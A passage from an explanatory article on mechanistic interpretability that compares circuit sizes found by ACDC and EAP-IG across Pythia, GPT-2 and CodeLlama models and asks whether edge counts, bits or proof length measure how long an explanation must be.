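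The CodeLlama circuits have 2.7 and 3.8 times as many edges as GPT-2 small's 390-edge circuit for IOI, but their shares of the graph are 45 and 32 times smaller. Neither pair of ratios measures growth with model size, because picking a name and evaluating a Boolean expression are different tasks. Also, the IOI circuit probably matched its model poorly, while the CodeLlama circuits give the same answer as the full model on about nine prompts in ten.

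Percentages become even harder to interpret when each token position has its own edges. For the grading tasks of Feldhus and colleagues, 200 edges were usually enough. That is about 0.0001% of Llama-3.1-8B's graph for a 100-token prompt, and the percentage would be 18 times smaller for a 1,000-token prompt.

### One copying task in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task, the algorithm and the type of graph the same across models. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and the first five words again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random words.

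The study ran ACDC on each Pythia model at eleven thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001. It ruled out any threshold if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence, then chose one of the rest. At the chosen threshold, it extracted 15 more circuits, using three samples of words in each of five frequency conditions. The edge counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

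| Model | Threshold | KL divergence | Share of edges | Edges | Average over 15 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.00158 | 0.24 | 32.9% | 440 | 410 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.000631 | 0.28 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.000251 | 0.29 | 4.3% | 3,470 | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00158 | 0.48 | 9.4% | 940 | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.000631 | 0.50 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 2,260 |

(As printed, the deletion rule compares the circuit's total KL divergence with the threshold. The final divergences are 150 to 1,200 times the thresholds, so the runs must have limited the increase per edge, as ACDC normally does.)

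From Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, the circuit's share of the graph's edges falls by almost two thirds, while its edge count rises by a factor of two and a half. From Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B, the share more than doubles while the count falls by almost three quarters, because Pythia-1B has more parameters but its graph has only an eighth as many edges. Pooling percentages from different models can also create false patterns. A circuit's share of the graph correlates at 0.96 with the proportion of its edges that appear in every frequency condition when all the models are pooled, but the average correlation within a single model is 0.01.

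The circuits being counted aren't all equally faithful. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B have the same threshold, but the larger model's circuit has nearly twice the KL divergence. One likely reason is that ACDC can delete more edges from a larger graph, and each deletion can raise the divergence slightly.

The five models fall into two groups, each with similar divergences. The three smallest have divergences between 0.24 and 0.29, and their circuits have 8.1, 9.0 and 8.5 edges per component (head or MLP), so the number of edges grows almost in proportion to the number of components. The other two have divergences of about 0.5 and circuits with 6.5 and 5.1 edges per component, so the number of edges grows somewhat more slowly than the number of components.

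This regularity could be partly luck. Moving the threshold by one step changes the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three, as much as the difference between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Pythia-70M is also a doubtful starting point because it gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right, depending on how common the words are, while the other models get at least 92.9% right.

### The same number of edges from another method

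Bayat Makou and colleagues also ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the same number as in the ACDC circuits. For Pythia-160M and larger models, the resulting circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. They then enlarged the EAP-IG circuits until they recovered about half of the model's accuracy. The edge counts in the second-to-last column are calculated from the published multiples.

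| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at the same size | Edges EAP-IG needs for about half | Accuracy at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% | 610 | 36% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 2,820 | 49% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 10,600 | 58% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 2,730 | 58% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 11,300 | 60% |

The apparent growth in circuit size depends on the method. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B, the average ACDC circuit grows by a factor of 1.6 and the EAP-IG circuit by a factor of 4. The EAP-IG counts closely follow the size of the graph. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have graphs of about the same size, and their EAP-IG circuits have nearly the same number of edges. The same is true of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B.

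These counts are generous upper bounds. The researchers tried only certain multiples of the ACDC size, such as three and five, so a smaller circuit might have reached the target. They also took the highest-ranked edges without requiring them to connect, and name disconnected edges as a weakness of the method. The greedy procedure of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov might have needed fewer edges.

### New words change the list more than its length

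The five frequency conditions show how much an edge list depends on the prompts. In the four larger models, rare words gave somewhat larger circuits than common words. The calculated edge counts for the rarest and most common words were about 3,950 and 3,300 in Pythia-410M, and about 2,580 and 2,010 in Pythia-1.4B.

The choice of edges varied much more. The next table gives the average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all the edges that appear in either one:

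| Model | New words of the same frequency | Words of a different frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Most of the change comes from drawing new words, and the difference in frequency adds only one to three percentage points. If two Pythia-1.4B circuits are the same size, an overlap of 38.5% means that about 44% of the edges in each, or roughly 1,000, are missing from the other, compared with fewer than 50 edges in Pythia-70M. Despite these differences in edges, circuits did about equally well on another sample of words from the same frequency band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

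Edges that appeared in only one frequency condition weren't specialised for it either. Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition where ACDC had found the edges.

To check that this test can detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the recall circuits 29 to 47.

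They attribute the shifting edge lists in larger models partly to redundant pathways, among which ACDC makes a somewhat arbitrary choice. This raises the possibility that larger circuits are larger only because they collect more stray edges. Their second task, subject–verb agreement, suggests otherwise. In their version, a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. Keeping only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions preserved the circuits' accuracy and left 28 to 367 edges, depending on the model. That is hardly fewer than in the individual circuits:

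| Model | Edges in the agreement circuit | Share of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 2.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 99 | 0.86% |
| Pythia-410M | 133 | 0.17% |
| Pythia-1B | 151 | 1.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 386 | 0.48% |

The counts are published averages over nine circuits, and the percentages are calculated. The circuits keep an average of 89.5% to 93.8% of the model's accuracy, so they are about equally faithful by that measure. The average edge count rises with every increase in parameters, even from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B, where the copying circuit shrank along with the graph. Edge counts differ as much between tasks as between models. Pythia-410M's copying circuit has about 27 times as many edges as its agreement circuit, compared with 6 times as many in Pythia-1.4B.

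### Four tasks at 80% of the model's performance

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to hold faithfulness constant across model sizes. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on IOI, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and subject–verb agreement. At each of 154 points during training, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and built circuits greedily. They used binary search to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, using no more than 5% of the model's edges.

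Tigges and colleagues report circuit sizes in nodes rather than edges. The average number of nodes correlates with model size on all four tasks, with correlations of 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They suggest that larger models spread one role over more heads. On IOI, heads with the same main functions appear in small and large models, so the additional heads seem to repeat existing steps more than they add new ones.

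The correlations are weaker evidence of growth than their size suggests, because Pythia has only six models in this range. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for Greater-Than does. Pythia-70M has the fewest nodes on IOI, but it never learns the task, so its small circuits don't show how few nodes IOI needs.

The 5% limit may also have contributed. With unsplit heads, it allows up to 66 edges in Pythia-70M and about 27,000 in Pythia-2.8B. The averages include early points in training, when the models can't yet do the tasks and, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, the circuits mean little. If a failed search returns the largest circuit allowed, those points would raise the average most in the largest models.

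The 5% limit is well below the 13% to 27% of edges that EAP-IG needed to recover half the accuracy on copying in the four larger models. Besides the different tasks and the greedy construction, the measures differ in difficulty. Tigges and colleagues compare right answers with chosen wrong ones, whereas a copying circuit has to rank the right word above every other word in the vocabulary.

### How the circuit grows with the graph

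Four comparisons within the Pythia family keep the task, the measure and the type of graph the same, and faithfulness roughly equal. The next table gives the factor by which the model's components, all its edges and the edges in its circuit grow from the smaller model to the larger one:

| Comparison | Faithfulness | Components | All edges | Circuit edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ACDC, 70M to 410M | KL divergence 0.24 to 0.29 | 7.6 | 61 | 8.0 |
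| Copying, ACDC, 1B to 1.4B | KL divergence 0.48 to 0.50 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Copying, EAP-IG, 160M to 1.4B | Accuracy 49% to 60% | 2.6 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Agreement, ACDC, 70M to 1.4B | About 90% to 94% of the model's accuracy | 7.6 | 61 | 13 |

In every row the circuit grows and its percentage falls. The circuit grows more slowly than the number of components in one row and considerably faster in two, but never nearly fast enough to keep the percentage constant.

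The number of components can't fully explain circuit size, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have identical graphs but the agreement circuit is almost three times as large in Pythia-1.4B. The EAP-IG copying circuit is about the same size in both. ACDC's copying circuit is 36% smaller on average in Pythia-1.4B, but it also matches its model less closely. CodeLlama-13B has 1,640 heads and MLPs, four times as many as either Pythia model, so applying even the table's rough proportionality to it would be a long extrapolation.

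## What an edge count says about the size of an explanation

If a circuit has more edges in a larger model, it is tempting to conclude that the behaviour takes more explaining there. Gao and colleagues consider two possibilities for complex behaviour in capable models. Their method might return enormous circuits simply because it divides the model so finely, and automated tools might still make sense of them. Or the models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A circuit of a million edges is compatible with both. Getting from the edge count to the second possibility takes an argument with three premises:

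1. The circuit is close to the smallest one that works.
2. The nodes of the graph are the right parts for describing what the model does.
3. No rule shorter than the list generates the same edges.

If all three are true, an explanation has to be about as long as the edge list.

### From edges to bits

Testing the argument requires a common unit for measuring a list of edges and a rule that might replace it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity. *Parsimony* is the number of entities in an explanation, so an edge count is a measure of parsimony. *Conciseness* is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. *Complexity*, in Kolmogorov's sense, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that parsimony counts very complicated and very simple entities alike, and that it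 is often unclear what counts as one entity. They report that description length worked better than a count for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into learned features. It gave them a principled way to choose the number of features and avoided unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

For a list of edges, the bits are easy to calculate. A graph with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{n}$ different sets of $n$ edges, so naming one of them takes

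$$\log_2 \binom{E}{n} \approx n\left(\log_2 \frac{E}{n} + 1.44\right)$$

bits, where the approximation holds if $n$ is much smaller than $E$. (Stating $n$ itself takes at most another 15 bits in GPT-2 small.) All the bits in the next table are calculated.

| Set of edges | Edges kept | Edges in the graph | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 32,491 | 0 |
| Greater-Than circuit from ACDC | 68 | 32,491 | 700 |
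| A circuit of the same size with MLPs split into neurons | 68 | 633,131,425 | 1,670 |
| IOI reconstruction, with links inside heads | 1,041 | 32,923 | 6,660 |
| Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | 13,800 |

Doubling the number of edges in the graph adds one bit per circuit edge, because each edge has to be picked out from twice as many. The 68 edges in the neuron graph therefore take 2.4 times as many bits to specify as the 68 edges between heads and MLPs. As percentages of their graphs, the two sets differ by a factor of about 19,500, so bits adjust for graph size much less than percentages do.

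The first row shows what this measure leaves out. Keeping every edge takes no bits, because there is only one way to do it, but the complete model is not a short explanation of itself. The bits measure an instruction to someone who already has the model and only needs to know which connections to keep. A fuller measure adds the cost of describing the nodes:

$$\log_2 \binom{E}{n} + \sum_{v} D(v),$$

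where $D(v)$ is the number of bits needed to describe what node $v$ computes on the task, and the sum runs over the nodes in the circuit. Researchers can calculate the first term for any published circuit. They rarely know the second.

### Fewer edges can take longer to describe

None of the search methods is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, so a large circuit may be the result of a poor search. If several unrelated methods all returned large circuits at a strict level of faithfulness, it would be less likely that a much smaller one exists. But even a proven minimum wouldn't show that the explanation has to be long, because a circuit with more edges may have a shorter description.

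Listing the 1,041 edges of the IOI reconstruction takes 6,660 bits, but Conmy and colleagues generated them from a diagram that can be described in fewer than 400. The diagram has 26 heads in seven classes. Identifying those heads among the model's 144 takes 95 bits, and assigning each one to a class takes 73. Using one bit to mark each possible arrow among the classes, the input, the MLPs and the output as present or absent, with queries, keys and values kept separate, adds about 200.

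Suppose that this reconstruction is the IOI circuit that Shi and colleagues could shrink by a fifth, and that the 208 unnecessary edges follow no pattern. Naming those edges takes about 750 bits. The pruned circuit then has fewer edges, but its description is about three times as long as the recipe for the original. (The original is so regular partly because people filled in whole groups of edges at once. A circuit from ACDC may have no such recipe.)

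An exact list also contains more detail than necessary when many different lists work equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that search algorithms draw from a class of interchangeable circuits. If $M$ sets of $n$ edges work, an explanation only has to specify one of them. If all the possible sets are put in a random order, the first working one should appear after about $\binom{E}{n}/M$ sets, so stating its position takes about $\log_2 \binom{E}{n} - \log_2 M$ bits. For instance, if each of the 68 Greater-Than edges had one equally good substitute, there would be $2^{68}$ working sets, and the length of the description would fall from 700 bits to about 630.

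### When the nodes are the wrong parts

Heads and MLPs are units of the architecture, and training may not give each of them a job that makes sense alone. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that a model's mechanisms generally don't correspond to its individual neurons, heads or layers. In their example, many neurons in several layers might together store the fact that the sky is blue, although a single pattern of weights across those layers implements it. Describing this mechanism neuron by neuron would be accurate but unnecessarily long.

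One test network, with weights set by hand, computes up to four functions of a number $x$, each with its own on-off switch. Each function is the sum of a sine wave, a cosine wave and a constant, and ten neurons approximate it with straight segments. Every neuron reads $x$ and the switch and writes to the output, which makes three edges per neuron and 30 per function. With 20 neurons the approximation could be closer and would take 60 edges, but the formula would be the same. The edge count in this network measures how finely the neurons approximate the curve and gives little information about how complicated the curve is.

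Braun and colleagues propose a method that splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be active on any one input. In the hand-built network, the method found four components that mostly matched one function each. However, this was the best of many runs, small changes to the settings produced very different results, and some weights ended up in the wrong component. The other successes are also in toy models, so the results are much stronger evidence that better parts can exist than that anyone can find them in a language model.

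There is still a good case for using heads and neurons. The architecture already defines them, while learned parts need their own descriptions. Gao and colleagues point out that circuits of learned features become readable by abstracting away computations that researchers only partly understand, so they may reflect the choice of abstraction as well as the model. A circuit with six learned parts is not a short explanation if each part takes a page to define. The total should therefore include $D(v)$, but the number of edges is still not a substitute for that total.

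### One rule at fifty positions

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and a circuit needs the edge from the layer 8 MLP to the layer 9 MLP at every token. In the position-resolved graph of GPT-2 small, these are 50 of about 2.2 million edges, and listing them takes about 840 bits. The instruction "this edge, at every token" takes 15 bits to name the edge and a few more for the rule. If the rule has three exceptions, naming those tokens adds 14 bits. The grouping also reflects the model's structure. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the 50 copies of the layer 9 MLP perform the same calculation on different inputs.

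Braun and colleagues derive when such grouping saves bits. In their scheme, a description lists the components that are active on an input. With $C$ components in total, naming one takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and giving its strength takes $\alpha$ bits for each elementary piece it contains. The cost for an input $x$ is

$$\sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\big),$$

where $r_c$ is the number of elementary pieces in component $c$. Two pieces that are active together cost $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits as separate components and $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ as one, so merging them saves $\log_2 C$ bits. On an input that needs only one of the pieces, the merged component wastes $\alpha$ bits. Merging therefore pays if

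$$p_{\text{both}} \log_2 C > p_{\text{one}}\, \alpha,$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of inputs that use both pieces and $p_{\text{one}}$ the share that use exactly one. (The inequality follows from their formula by arithmetic.) If we treat the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small as the pieces and set $\alpha$ to 8 bits, grouping two edges pays once inputs that need both are a little more than half as common as inputs that need only one.

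The result depends on $\alpha$, which the researcher chooses. At $\alpha = 0$ the shortest description merges the whole network into one component, while a very large $\alpha$ leaves only elementary pieces. So description length, much like an edge count, depends on a choice about how finely to divide the model. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to specify each component's weights.

An edge list without a visible pattern may still have a shorter rule. A list drawn at random would almost certainly have none, because there are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in 500 of the possible sets of 68 edges can have one that saves ten bits or more. But circuits come from training, which can produce the same solution many times, and the IOI recipe shows how large the saving can be. A failed search for a rule doesn't settle the matter either, because no algorithm can find the shortest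 description of every possible list.

Grouping can also hide real differences. Gao and colleagues merged redundant nodes in their four-edge circuit. They think this was harmless there, but warn that such merging can conceal nodes that serve several purposes. A proposed rule therefore needs its own faithfulness test on new prompts, using exactly the edges it generates.

### Few edges between large parts

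The reverse inference, from few edges to a simple explanation, fails more easily. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small has only three edges, from the input to one MLP, from that MLP to a second, and from the second to the output. Specifying the edges takes 42 bits. But each MLP has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million parameters, so writing out both at 16 bits per parameter would take about 150 million bits. The circuit could have the same three edges whether the task depends on a tiny part of the MLPs that follows a one-sentence rule or on thousands of unrelated facts stored in them.

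Two hypothetical models complete spans of years with the same 68 edges, which take 700 bits to describe. In the first model, the late MLPs raise the probability of every two-digit ending greater than the starting year's. In the second, they raise a different, arbitrary set of endings for each starting year. With 100 possible starting years and 100 endings, describing the second model's MLPs takes a table of 10,000 yes-or-no entries, or 10,000 bits, while one short inequality describes the first model's.

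In the Greater-Than circuit, the comparison takes place inside late MLPs. ACDC recovered all five types of component that people had found by hand, but the explanation of what each type does came from the earlier manual work. Conmy and colleagues treat explaining each node as a separate step after the search, which their algorithm doesn't automate.

Some of the smallest circuits in recent work leave the same gap. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on mixed-up sequences. Each state in a sequence is a list of five numbers, and a fixed matrix turns it into the next state. Every sequence has its own matrix and its own label. The prompt breaks a sequence off and later resumes it after repeating the label, and the model has to predict how the sequence continues. Daniels and colleagues used a version of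 Edge Pruning to find one circuit for the first prediction after the label and another for the second:

| | Edges | Error on the first prediction | Error on the second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

(The published total fits 12 layers of 12 heads and an extra embedding node. The paper describes a model with eight heads per layer, which would have 15,656 edges. The pruned model came from an earlier training run, so it may have had a different design.)

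The two circuits share no edges, which is good evidence that the predictions use different connections. But 40 edges don't show how the network continues a sequence whose matrix it has never seen, because the nodes are whole MLPs and attention heads, and the computation happens inside them.

The explanation came mostly from experiments with altered prompts. When Daniels and colleagues replaced the label with that of another sequence in the prompt, the first prediction went wrong but later ones barely changed. The model seems to use the label for the first prediction and the states it has just seen for the later ones. The circuit for the first prediction has five times as many edges as the circuit for later ones, but its description, "find the sequence with this label", is no longer than the other's, "find the sequence that this state continues".

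A short edge list is much better evidence of a short explanation when the nodes are small. For their sparse models, where each edge is a single weight, Gao and colleagues use the number of edges in a circuit, averaged over their tasks, as their main measure of interpretability. The nine-edge circuit for closing strings shows why this is reasonable. If the model has ten million non-zero weights, identifying one weight takes 23 bits and giving its value takes perhaps 16, so nine edges need about 350 bits. Adding a constant at each of the 12 nodes to cover biases and the average contributions of removed nodes takes about 200 more. Those 550 bits specify almost the whole calculation, since the remaining operations are standard parts of the architecture, whereas the 700 bits for the Greater-Than circuit specify only which connections to keep.

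Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took about a day of researcher time. Some nodes, such as the one that tracks nesting depth in lists, encode information in the strength of their activation, so an explanation has to cover that too. Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

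Single weights can also be hard to explain, even when their values are known. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that 15% of weights are individually interpretable in the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Weights in small, hand-checked circuits may be interpretable more often than the average weight.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

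Proof length can measure an explanation's size in a way that accounts for its nodes as well as its edges. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation into a proof that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. They measure the proof's length by the computation needed to check it. A brute-force proof needs no explanation, because it runs the model on every possible input. If a prompt can combine any of 100 nouns with any of 100 starting years, that takes 10,000 runs. An explanation that puts a reliable limit on the noun's influence could reduce this to 100 runs and one extra calculation.

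Such a proof has to account for what happens inside each node. If nobody understands the two MLPs in the three-edge circuit, the proof has to work through their behaviour numerically, which makes it longer. Gross and colleagues tested this idea on 151 transformers with several kinds of proof. They measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour under the proof's assumptions. Proofs that used less understanding of the model tended to be longer, and the parts that were hard to shorten seemed to belong to components they didn't understand. Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, so a fair comparison has to hold the guarantee fixed, just as a comparison of edge counts has to hold faithfulness fixed.

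Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a more promising way to evaluate explanations than circuits alone. One of their complaints is that circuit research gives no credit for explaining related tasks with the same parts. Summed edge counts have the same weakness. If two circuits share a head, the sum may count its edges twice, but a joint explanation has to describe the head's function only once. Explaining ten tasks together could therefore take much less text than explaining each separately.

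But proof length can't yet replace edge counts for language models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where a proof has to bound many small interfering effects. The proof may have to account for each one even if the main mechanism is simple, so a long proof doesn't rule out a short explanation either.
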